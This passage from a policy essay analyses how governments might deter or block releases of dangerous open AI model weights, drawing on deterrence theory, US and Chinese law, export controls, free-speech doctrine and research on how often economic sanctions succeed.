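The deterrent effect depended on how much a country needed the United States. According to Brown University's account of Miller's work, the only countries that started nuclear programmes after 1980 were Iran and Iraq, which depended on the United States very little. Similarly, such a law might restrain a laboratory that relies on American chips and customers but have little effect on one that does without them. A nuclear programme also takes years, which gives sanctions time to take effect before the weapon exists.

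A threat written into law can also lack credibility. Legislators often let a president waive sanctions, and developers can see that the penalty may be waived. The law must also define a frontier model. It is easy to check whether weights are public, but whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on the test, which leaves room for an excuse not to punish, and both sides will want one. A later government may not share the commitment either. An essay in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's work expresses doubt that Congress's activism can survive party polarisation, citing Donald Trump's reversal of his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran.

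**Delegation.** Schelling suggests handing the threat to an agent who is rewarded for carrying it out and does not bear the cost. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver because it has to protect its reputation for future accidents. A government could similarly require an independent agency to penalise releases. But governments can usually overrule, defund or reorganise their agencies, and they are most tempted to do so when *k* is high. An agency that did ignore *k* might also start a trade war over a minor release.

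**Coalition commitments.** Several governments can promise one another that they will punish a release. Each then risks its standing with allies if it backs down, which raises *r*, and together they can close more markets to the releaser, which raises *c*. However, each member would prefer that the others bear the cost of punishing, and any member that keeps trading with the releaser weakens the penalty.

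Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a related case, a treaty between the NATO countries and China to limit the computing power used in training. He assumes that members cannot shut down one another's projects, which leaves damage to their reputation as the main reason to comply. The credibility of a coalition's threat therefore depends partly on whether its own members would keep to the agreement. Finke mentions that members could instead hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt development by withholding its key. That would be a much stronger commitment, but no such system exists. He also expects members to want a way out, and recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A laboratory whose government was leaving would then know when the penalties would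 lapse, and might delay a release until that date.

**Partial penalties before release.** A threat becomes more believable if the enforcer can carry it out in small steps. In Schelling's example, a man who wants to kick a dog is threatened with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Publication takes only minutes and can't usefully be divided into steps, so the enforcer would have to penalize preparations, such as announcing a date or refusing a safety test. It could suspend one cloud contract at the announcement and another a few days later. Each suspension would do the enforcer little harm, and the developer could still end the pressure by calling off the release.

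In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recounts how US President Harry Truman used gradual pressure in June 1945 against French troops who had occupied part of northern Italy and refused to leave. Truman cut off their supplies until they withdrew. This worked because the troops could still reverse what they had done. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, so applying the same pressure then would be pointless.

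The main weakness of punishing preparations for a release is that developers can adapt. If announcing a release brings penalties, a laboratory can publish the weights without warning. Many preparations are also ordinary business, so a rule against them would hit firms that never meant to publish weights. Finally, the enforcer can no longer threaten a penalty it has already imposed, unless it credibly offers to lift it.

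### Assurance

A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if complying avoids the penalty. Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" works because it implies that the speaker will not shoot if the other person stops. This is why *c* in the model is an added cost. Suppose a developer expects a 20% chance of the same penalty of 30 even if it keeps its weights private. It then expects to lose 6 by holding back, so *q* must exceed 53% instead of 33% to deter it.

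The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that neglect of this point helps explain why American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more credible can make the promise of restraint less credible. For example, a law that imposes sanctions automatically may also make them hard to lift.

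Pauly gives three reasons why targets expect punishment whatever they do, and all of them could apply to AI laboratories.

- **Several demands at once.** South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear programme in the 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. A Chinese laboratory accused of distilling American models is in a similar position, since withholding its weights would not answer the accusation. Pauly's remedy is to tie a particular penalty to a particular demand, so that meeting it brings some relief.
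- **Several enforcers.** A deal with the White House may not bind Congress or an allied government. The Obama administration dealt with this in its negotiations with Iran partly by arranging limits on congressional oversight of sanctions relief. A larger coalition makes the problem worse, because more governments can spoil the bargain.
- **Fear of revealing too much.** Iraq admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew about its weapons programmes. The United States and Britain reassured Libya by sharing some of what their spies had learned, so that it knew a confession would not surprise them. A laboratory that lets a foreign government test an unpublished model may likewise worry that the results will bring new demands.

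Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested part of this theory in a survey experiment that asked Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China, varying China's power and its record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more believable but its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made its assurances more believable. Respondents were most willing to accept China's demands when they believed both its threats and its assurances. Survey respondents have less at stake than a government or a company, but the result suggests that a powerful enforcer has to do more to make its assurances believable.

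A laboratory that agrees not to publish its weights still has the file, so it can publish if the enforcer breaks the agreement. That gives the enforcer a reason to keep its word. A state that disarms loses this leverage, as Libya did when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. The laboratory's leverage weakens as the model ages and rivals overtake it.

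### Denial and the warning it needs

Denial, or blocking a release, avoids the time-inconsistency that undermines punishment, because the government acts while it can still prevent the harm. Suppose the government expects a release to do it 50 units of harm and thinks blocking would work 80% of the time. Blocking would then prevent 40 units of harm on average, so the government has a reason to act whenever *k* is below 40, even if no future releaser hears of it.

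*Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay about threats to sabotage AI projects, notes that denial, or blocking a forbidden act, tends to be more stable than punishment but may fail to deter unless the act is almost certain to fail. Otherwise, a developer that loses little by trying will still try. The chance of stopping each release must be even higher when many developers could publish. A government with an 80% chance of stopping each of five independent releases has only a 33% chance of stopping them all.

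Denial also requires warning, because the enforcer has to learn that a dangerous model is coming, agree on a response and carry it out before the upload. How long that takes depends on what the enforcer tries to block. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). An enforcer that intervenes before or during training therefore has a large, visible target and possibly months to act.

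Once a model is trained, an enforcer would have to stop everyone who holds a copy of the weights from uploading it. Training routinely leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and Barnett, who also works at MIRI, points out that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted them all. Even the twelve days' notice that Moonshot gave for K3.1 Pro is little time for several governments to agree on a response, and a developer that publishes unannounced gives them none.

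Because open models trail closed ones, a government can roughly predict which capabilities are coming, but not which laboratory will publish them or when. To provide that information, Barnett proposes that governments require their own developers to report capabilities, protect whistleblowers and track progress abroad. Without such measures, he warns, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Reporting rules would not reach a foreign laboratory without its government's help, so an enforcer would have to rely on intelligence or an agreement.

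### Would alarmed leaders enforce?

Barnett accepts that leaders may be unwilling to commit to force. But he argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own country's AI development would probably also be worried enough to punish others who broke the rules.

This argument has some merit. A government that restrains its own companies gives up significant benefits, which shows that it takes the danger seriously. Foreign developers would then have reason to raise their estimate of *q*. The United States gives them no such reason today, because it lets its own companies publish similar models.

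But a government's willingness to lose money and political support by restraining a domestic company does not prove that it would risk retaliation or war by punishing a nuclear-armed state. Schelling made the same distinction about defence, arguing that nobody doubts a country will fight for its own territory, but that it must work constantly to keep its promises to fight abroad credible. In 1956 Western governments cared about Hungary and had powerful armies, but they did not intervene when Soviet forces acted there, because they feared that a clash might escalate.

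Alarm also has less effect on punishment than Barnett's argument suggests. A leader who fears a model has a strong reason to stop its release, but once the weights are out, that fear raises *r* only if the leader also expects later releases to be dangerous and believes that punishing this one will discourage them. A leader convinced that the worst has already happened might prefer to use money and goodwill to repair software and prepare hospitals, and might need the releaser's help to do it. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for denial, because the most frightened leaders have the most to gain from stopping a release in time.

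## Can a government punish its own firms and citizens for publishing weights?

A government can threaten its own developers more credibly than foreign ones because it knows who they are, its courts have jurisdiction over them, and punishing them does not provoke another state. But as of December 2026, no country appears to have made publishing frontier weights an offence in itself. US state laws require disclosure, the European Union can order a model off its market, and the harshest US action so far, against Anthropic in June 2026, concerned a hosted service rather than published weights.

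### State laws in California and New York

California came closest to regulating release with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from publicly releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. It made no exception for open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, the backlash against the bill's inclusion of open models helps explain why later federal rules left them out.

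Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and mainly regulates disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

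California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators cut this maximum from $10 million (California State Assembly analysis). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. A developer that reports honestly and follows its own plan can publish weights without breaking the law, even if the weights turn out to be very dangerous.

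New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish risk-management plans, follow them and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The amended act also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so developers' duties could grow.

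Fines of this size would do little to deter a release even if they applied to it. The company in the earlier example gained $10 million by publishing, so even a guaranteed fine of $1 million or $3 million would not change its decision. The state laws are more useful for warning officials, but a developer can file California's report on the day it publishes, which gives them no time to respond.

### Federal bills

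Senator Josh Hawley proposed much harsher penalties in two bills in 2025. The first would ban the export of AI models to China and the import of models from China, including open-source ones. Violators would face the penalties in American export-control law, including up to 20 years in prison. Because anyone in China can download a public file, an American laboratory that published weights would almost certainly be exporting them to China.

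Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. Chinese users could still get the weights through theft or intermediaries, and the ban would do nothing about misuse by Americans. These are good objections to a rule about who receives a model, but they are weaker against a rule that stops a particular model from being published.

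Hawley's second bill comes closer to such a rule. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. After ten days, the fine would exceed the $10 million gain in the example. But a developer that had published weights could not end the violation by withdrawing them, so a court would have to decide when the daily fines should end.

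Neither bill appears to have become law. Both will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

### Export control and the exemption for published material

The US Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive software or technology abroad, or to share it with a foreigner inside the United States. Its rules normally exempt "published" material, meaning material that anyone can obtain.

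In January 2025 the department applied export controls to model weights for the first time. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), exporters needed a licence to send anyone, anywhere in the world, closed weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule made an exception for approved recipients in the United States and 18 partner countries. The department would normally refuse applications for recipients based elsewhere. The rule also covered some weights that foreign developers had trained on American-designed chips.

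Open weights were exempt, as were closed weights less powerful than the best open model. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. Oddly, a laboratory would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but apparently not to publish them worldwide.

The rule never had much effect. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

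Commerce could narrow the exemption for published material, as it has done before. It still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has also controlled certain files posted online that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. It could write a similar exception for weights above a stated capability, but defending that exception in court would be harder.

### The order against Anthropic

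In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could act quickly without a new rule. Anthropic had just released two versions of one model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with extra safeguards on Fable 5 for public use. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another company told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. They asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it.

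At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before foreign nationals could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal charges. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

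Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reason for the order. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process. Commerce exempted some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Brittany Miller's Fox Business article *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

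The legal basis for the Commerce Department's directive was doubtful. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce often sends such letters about chip exports to China, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce had stated in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would grant the power that Commerce assumed it had. A customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, so the dispute ended without a ruling.

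The order worked because the models were not open-weight, so Anthropic still controlled them and could turn them off. But a similar letter sent the day before an open-weight release might stop an American developer from publishing. The objection about remote use would not apply, because publishing weights does send a file abroad. The developer could still invoke the exemption for published material and the constitutional right to free speech.

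The episode should raise American developers' estimate of *q*, the chance that the government will act on a threat. MacCarthy considers the administration's safety reviews "voluntary in name only" because further export controls are possible. But other companies can learn little from a private letter to one company about which models would prompt another. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control based on technical thresholds. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence, as deterrence requires.

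### Are weights speech?

In the US, the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. A court first asks whether the amendment covers an activity, and then whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict that activity. American courts have considered both questions for computer code, but apparently not yet for model weights.

The early cases concerned encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor challenged a rule that required a licence before he could publish the code for his encryption method. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to explain and test ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment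 protects source code generally. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

The Third Circuit took a narrower view in February 2026, in a case involving Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing firearms. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute such files to people without a gun manufacturer's licence. The offence carries five to ten years in prison, which makes the law one of the closest American parallels to a criminal ban on publishing weights.

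The court's opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), holds that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code". To decide whether code is covered, a court should consider its technical nature, its purpose, how people use it, what it communicates and who is communicating with whom. The company lost because its complaint did not explain these things, so the court never decided whether New Jersey could ban the files. Defense Distributed has asked the US Supreme Court to adopt the Sixth Circuit's approach. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

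A developer could reasonably argue that weights are speech. It publishes them partly so that other researchers can examine them, as Bernstein wanted for his code. Weights also do nothing until someone loads them into a program on suitable chips and decides what to ask. Defense Distributed makes a similar argument that its files need other software, a printer and human judgment to produce a gun. In the DeCSS case, the Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment can cover even object code, the version of a program meant for machines.

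The case that the weights file itself is not speech seems stronger. No person writes the individual numbers, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. Most people download weights to run them. Researchers do learn from them, but the Third Circuit rejected the idea that anything that can teach is speech, observing that robbing a bank would teach someone how to rob one. It also compared code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as products even though they convey information.

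The answer may depend on who publishes the weights and why. A university that releases weights with a paper on how the model works would have a stronger First Amendment claim than someone who uploads a model with its safeguards removed and no explanation. *Junger* might not settle the question, because weights aren't source code. The First Amendment would more clearly protect the accompanying paper, so a law that barred developers from describing their methods would be much harder to defend than one that covered only the weights.

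If the First Amendment covers weights, the government could still restrict them. The court in *Junger* called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and burden no more speech than necessary. A ban on models that had demonstrated a specific ability to carry out cyberattacks might pass this test, but a ban on all open weights above a computing threshold would be more likely to fail because it would also cover harmless models.

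### Penalties that act before publication

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop people from publishing. They are generally more willing to allow punishment after publication, but punishment cannot recover the weights.

Under a licensing rule, developers must get permission before they publish weights, so enforcement does not depend on officials discovering a particular release in time. Publishing without permission is an offence even if nobody is harmed. The licensing rule in *Bernstein* failed in the Ninth Circuit because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or adequate review by a court. A licensing law for weights would have a better chance if it named the dangerous capabilities, set a short deadline for officials to decide and let developers appeal quickly to a judge.

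An injunction, a court order against a particular publisher, can also stop a release before it happens, but only if the government learns of the plan first. The best-known precedent for technical information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. A federal judge blocked the article, partly because the harm from wrongly allowing publication could be irreversible. About six months later, the government dropped the case because a newspaper had printed similar information, and no appeals court ruled on the merits.

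A government could make a similar argument about weights that would help someone build a weapon. The case also shows a limit of injunctions, since an order against one publisher does not bind another with the same information. An injunction against an American laboratory would lose much of its value once a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable model, perhaps only months later.

A duty to test gives the government warning of a release but does not stop it unless the law also makes the developer wait for the result. Suppose a law required 30 days between submitting a model for testing and publishing its weights. Officials could use that time to seek an injunction, and a developer that published early would clearly commit an offence. No American law now requires such a wait. California's reporting duty and the federal review both let the developer decide when to release the weights.

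Fines and prison sentences come only after publication, but the prospect of them can still deter a publisher with a known name and address. Defense Distributed says it began to screen customers and refused to supply New Jersey residents after the state threatened legal action and passed its law. It says it also stopped publishing new files because of the legal climate. But its early files, which visitors had downloaded millions of times, remain on other websites where people reposted them. Criminal penalties might make an established laboratory similarly cautious.

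### Chinese controls on Chinese releasers

Chinese firms publish the strongest open weights, so a Chinese ban would affect the supply more than an American one. Beijing also faces no comparable constitutional barrier to requiring a licence. China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology keep a list of technologies that firms may not export freely. In 2020 they added algorithms that recommend content, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

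In the summer of 2026 Chinese officials considered treating advanced AI in a similar way. They discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that the controls under consideration extended to model weights, training data and chip designs. Unlike Western advocates of restriction, Beijing wanted to keep valuable technology at home as well as to protect national security.

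On 17 July China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a decision against controls. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, was less certain. Xi had demanded security and controllability in the same speech, and Chinese policymakers have long insisted on both development and security without explaining which comes first. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 ten days after the speech.

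In October, the two ministries made a more concrete proposal to control exports of 23 AI technologies with uses in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The proposal would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Firms would have to register specified exports in advance until the ministries finished the catalogue.

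The proposal's effect depends largely on whether the final catalogue covers general models. GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks, but it also does ordinary programming and office work. If the ministries count it as a cyber tool, Z.ai may need permission to publish GLM-5.3's successor. If the catalogue covers only dedicated hacking products, most open-weight releases will continue as before. The proposal did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

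## How often do economic sanctions change what a target does?

A government usually cannot prosecute a foreign developer for publishing weights, so it has to threaten the developer's business or the economy of the developer's home country. Scholars' estimates of how often such pressure worked in other disputes range from 4% to 56%, and several are close to a third.

### Four counts

The best-known count comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 episodes, begun between 1914 and 2000, in which a government withdrew or threatened to withdraw normal trade or finance from another country for a foreign-policy purpose. They excluded ordinary commercial disputes. Some episodes had several targets or phases, so they scored 204 outcomes. They rated each outcome from 1 to 4 on how far the sender (the country applying the pressure) got what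 it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two ratings and called 9 or more a success, so a partly achieved goal counted if sanctions had helped substantially.

By this standard, 70 of the 204 attempts (34%) succeeded. The rate was 51% for modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner. It was about 30% for changing a regime, weakening a military or forcing another major change of policy, and 21% for stopping a minor military adventure. In later figures published on Cato Unbound, sanctions with modest demands succeeded in 16 of 35 cases between 1970 and 2014, compared with 7 of 11 before 1970.

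*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) re-examined an earlier edition, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape found that force had settled 18 of the 40, and he found no evidence in another 8 that the target had conceded what the sender demanded. Another 6 were not economic sanctions by his definition, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, or 4% of the 115 cases.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers far more cases. Its dataset, TIES, has 1,412, of which 48% are purely trade disputes. The sender imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in 567. Targets gave in at least partly in 27% of all cases. The rate rises to 41% if negotiated settlements count as successes, and to 56% after also excluding cases that were still running or had no known outcome.

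The newer Global Sanctions Database covers only sanctions that governments imposed. The New York Times (2022) reported that senders had completely achieved 35% of their objectives, though two of the researchers cautioned that judging objectives and outcomes is partly subjective.

Sanctions on an AI laboratory would probably be narrow, and narrow sanctions seem to succeed less often. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a success rate of about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions but about 20% for most targeted ones, such as bans on selling luxury goods.

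### Why the counts disagree

The results differ partly because the researchers credit sanctions differently when other pressures act at the same time. Hufbauer and colleagues found that the sender achieved at least part of its goal in 54% of the outcomes they scored, but they counted only 34% as successes because they also required sanctions to have contributed substantially. Pape asked whether sanctions can work without force, so he removed cases in which an army or a blockade might have been decisive. His question is closer to that of an enforcer willing to freeze a laboratory's assets but not to use force over its weights.

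Success rates also depend on which cases are counted. Pape excluded trade disputes because he thought they revealed little about political demands. By his definitions, an American threat to punish China over human rights is a sanction, but the same threat over copyright is part of a trade war. A complaint about distillation resembles the copyright dispute, while a demand to keep dangerous weights private is closer to a security demand. TIES includes both kinds of case, so its higher success rates may apply better to complaints about distillation than to demands to keep weights private.

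Famous cases also tend to be long and unsuccessful, and researchers who search more thoroughly find shorter ones. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) compared two records of Russian pressure on other countries in the 1990s. The institute that published Hufbauer's work had listed five cases, of which 40% succeeded, while Drezner had found 39 uses or threats of sanctions, of which 59% succeeded.

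### Threats that succeed before sanctions begin

Drezner argues that the most effective sanctions are threatened but never imposed. Because sanctions hurt both sides, a target that would rather concede than suffer them should do so as soon as it believes the threat. A sender that would rather tolerate the target's conduct than suffer its own losses should not threaten sanctions. If both sides knew each other's preferences and could divide every issue, all threats would work and no government would impose sanctions. In practice, governments impose them when one side misjudges the other's resolve, when neither trusts the other to keep a bargain, or when the issue can't be divided. Sanctions therefore tend to fall on the targets most determined to resist, so studying only those cases understates the effect of economic pressure.

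To test this, Drezner needed a record of threats, which governments often make in private. He used American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, because formal procedures in these fields put threats on record. Of 195 cases, 135 ended at the threat stage and 60 ended with sanctions. Targets made significant concessions in 67% of the cases that ended with a threat and 42% of those that ended with sanctions. The rates were 92% and 53% for environmental rules, and 58% and zero for labour standards, though the United States imposed sanctions in only seven labour cases. In trade disputes they were 56% and 33%, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

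Other data also suggest that threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues found only 11 episodes that ended at the threat stage, but 9 of them succeeded. In TIES, senders succeeded in 46% of the cases that ended at the threat stage and 37% of those in which they imposed sanctions, counting settlements as successes. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites an analysis of TIES in which threats of severe costs were far more effective than other threats. In *Sanction threats*, Morgan (2025) still holds that sanctions look much more useful when one studies the threats.

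However, these comparisons overstate how often threats work. If a target ignores a threat and the sender then imposes sanctions, the case is counted with the imposed sanctions, even though the threat failed. If all 60 of the sanctions in Drezner's data followed a threat, as the formal procedures suggest, then 90 of 195 threats worked before sanctions began, which is 46% rather than 67%. The same correction is harder to make for TIES, because some senders imposed sanctions without warning. Depending on how many did, between 19% and 46% of threats worked on their own.

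Drezner called his findings "hardly conclusive", and they may not carry over to graver disputes. A government will probably fight harder for a strategic technology than for a fishing rule, although Drezner argues that telling a country to change its laws is a serious political demand whatever the subject. Governments may also avoid making threats they expect to fail, which would raise the success rate of those they do make. On the other hand, the data miss successes in which the target gave in before anyone made a recorded threat.

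### When the target cannot undo the act

Most sanctions are meant to end something that is still going on, such as an occupation, a tariff or the jailing of dissidents. If the threat of sanctions fails, imposing them can still work. In some of Drezner's environmental cases, the target changed its behaviour within days of sanctions starting, once it realised that the United States was not bluffing. A developer that wrongly took the threat for a bluff would already have published its weights by the time sanctions started.

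An enforcer trying to stop a release should therefore count only the concessions that targets made before sanctions began. In Drezner's data, 46% of targets made significant concessions at that stage, compared with 59% who made them either before or after sanctions began.

His figures also give a rough estimate of *q*, the chance that an enforcer carries out its threat. On the same assumption, 105 threats failed to win significant concessions, and the United States imposed sanctions in 60 of those cases (57%). It may have dropped some of the other threats because the target had made a small concession. The United States had a reason to impose these sanctions because they could still change the target's policy. Sanctions imposed after a release could not recover the weights, so *q* would probably be lower for releases.

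A 1994 American law, the Glenn Amendment, required the president to cut off financial assistance and restrict exports to countries that tested nuclear weapons. India tested anyway in 1998, and so did Pakistan. The sanctions could not undo the tests, and American farmers stood to lose large grain sales to Pakistan. Congress soon let the president waive the restrictions.

Threats have sometimes stopped a single act in time. After Paraguay's president removed General Cesar Oviedo as army commander in 1996, Oviedo gathered 5,000 troops at the edge of the capital. Members of the trade bloc Mercosur warned that they might expel Paraguay, and the United States expressed serious concern. Oviedo's fellow officers abandoned him and the coup attempt collapsed. But his troops were in plain sight, which gave other governments time to react and his colleagues time to reconsider, whereas uploading model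 weights requires no such visible preparation.

Even when a developer announces a release, an enforcer has little time to act by the standards of past cases. About half of the TIES cases with a known end date lasted more than a year, but Moonshot gave twelve days' notice before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro. An enforcer would have to make its threat well before any announcement, probably in a law that applied to every developer.

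The datasets are of little use for judging how well such a law would work. Morgan and colleagues exclude standing threats until a target violates them. They reason that the United States in a sense threatens every country that might test a nuclear device or sponsor terrorism, and that counting the countries that never intended to do either would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. This is sensible, but it means a law that deterred nine laboratories and failed to deter a tenth would appear in TIES as a single case that began with a violation.

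Sanctions imposed too late to stop one release might still discourage the next. Hufbauer and colleagues did not score this effect, because it is hard to know why a bystander held back. They do cite an estimate by the economist Ioana Petrescu that sanctioning one party to a military conflict made that party, and countries near it or with similar forces, 9% to 12% less likely to join a different conflict within five years. If the effect on AI developers were similar, sanctions would deter few of them.

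### What predicts success

Besides the size of the demand, the cost to the target is one of the better predictors of success. In the successes Hufbauer and colleagues identified, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% in the failures. Dependence on trade with the sender had a weaker effect, with the sender accounting for 33% of the target's trade in successes and 29% in failures.

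Good relations helped more, with senders succeeding in 46% of cases against friendly countries and 19% against hostile ones. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries also involved military force or the threat of it. Friendly countries have more to lose from a dispute and less reason to fear that the sender will exploit a concession later. Drezner's theory also predicts deadlock when both sides expect further conflict and the issue can't be divided.

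The evidence on whether multilateral support helps sanctions succeed is mixed. In TIES, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time and those by one country 31%. Hufbauer and colleagues found no overall difference in average cooperation between successes and failures. Senders may recruit allies mainly for difficult cases, which would hide some of the benefit. Cooperation was, however, higher in successes than in failures when the sender wanted to weaken a military or force another major policy change.

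Successful episodes were also shorter, averaging 4.4 years compared with 8.4 for failures. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend imposing sanctions quickly and at full strength, before the target can find other suppliers. But part of the difference must arise because success itself shortens an episode, which ends when the target gives in. Together, their predictors explained at most about a quarter of the variation in outcomes, so they are only a rough guide to which targets are more promising.

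### Two hypothetical releasers

Suppose the United States wants to stop two developers from publishing equally dangerous weights. One is a private company that is based in an allied democracy, buys American chips, and has many American customers. The other is a state-backed company in a rival power.

| Predictor | Firm in an allied state | State-backed firm in a rival power |
|---|---|---|
| Modest demand | Favourable: the firm can still sell access to the model | Doubtful: the state may see open release as national policy |
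| Dependence on the sender | Favourable: it needs American chips and customers | Weak: the state can replace lost income, though perhaps not chips |
| Relations | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Multilateral support | Uncertain: its own government may help or object | Uncertain: other countries may want the model |
| Speed | Favourable if the threat comes before the firm promises a release | Unfavourable if the state has prepared for sanctions |

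Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions against friendly countries succeeded 50% of the time when the demands were modest and 56% of the time when they sought major policy changes outside the military and regime-change categories. Against hostile countries, the rates were 13% and zero. These groups are small, and the result depends on how the relationship is classified. If the rival is counted as neutral because the two countries still trade heavily, the rates are 68% and 29%.

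These rates describe pressure on states, but both targets here are companies. The allied firm may give in more easily than a government would, because it does not have to win over voters and cannot spread the loss across an economy. But its government could resist. In 1981–82 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments refused to cooperate. Britain and several other countries have laws meant to keep their companies from complying with such demands. Washington would probably do better to persuade the ally to restrain its own company than to pressure the company directly.

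Sanctions could ruin the rival's company without putting much pressure on the state behind it, because the loss of one laboratory's foreign business would be far less than 3.3% of a large country's income. To threaten the state with a significant loss, the United States would have to widen the sanctions, at greater cost to itself.

Threats may work best when the rival already has its own reasons to hold back. Hufbauer and colleagues describe cases where threats alone succeeded as "easy victories" over targets that were probably already inclined to change course. China's proposed export controls on AI cyber technology suggest that Beijing might be such a target for some models. An American threat could help those in Beijing who favour controls, or it could make them appear to be giving in to Washington.

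## Can financial sanctions reach the publication of software?

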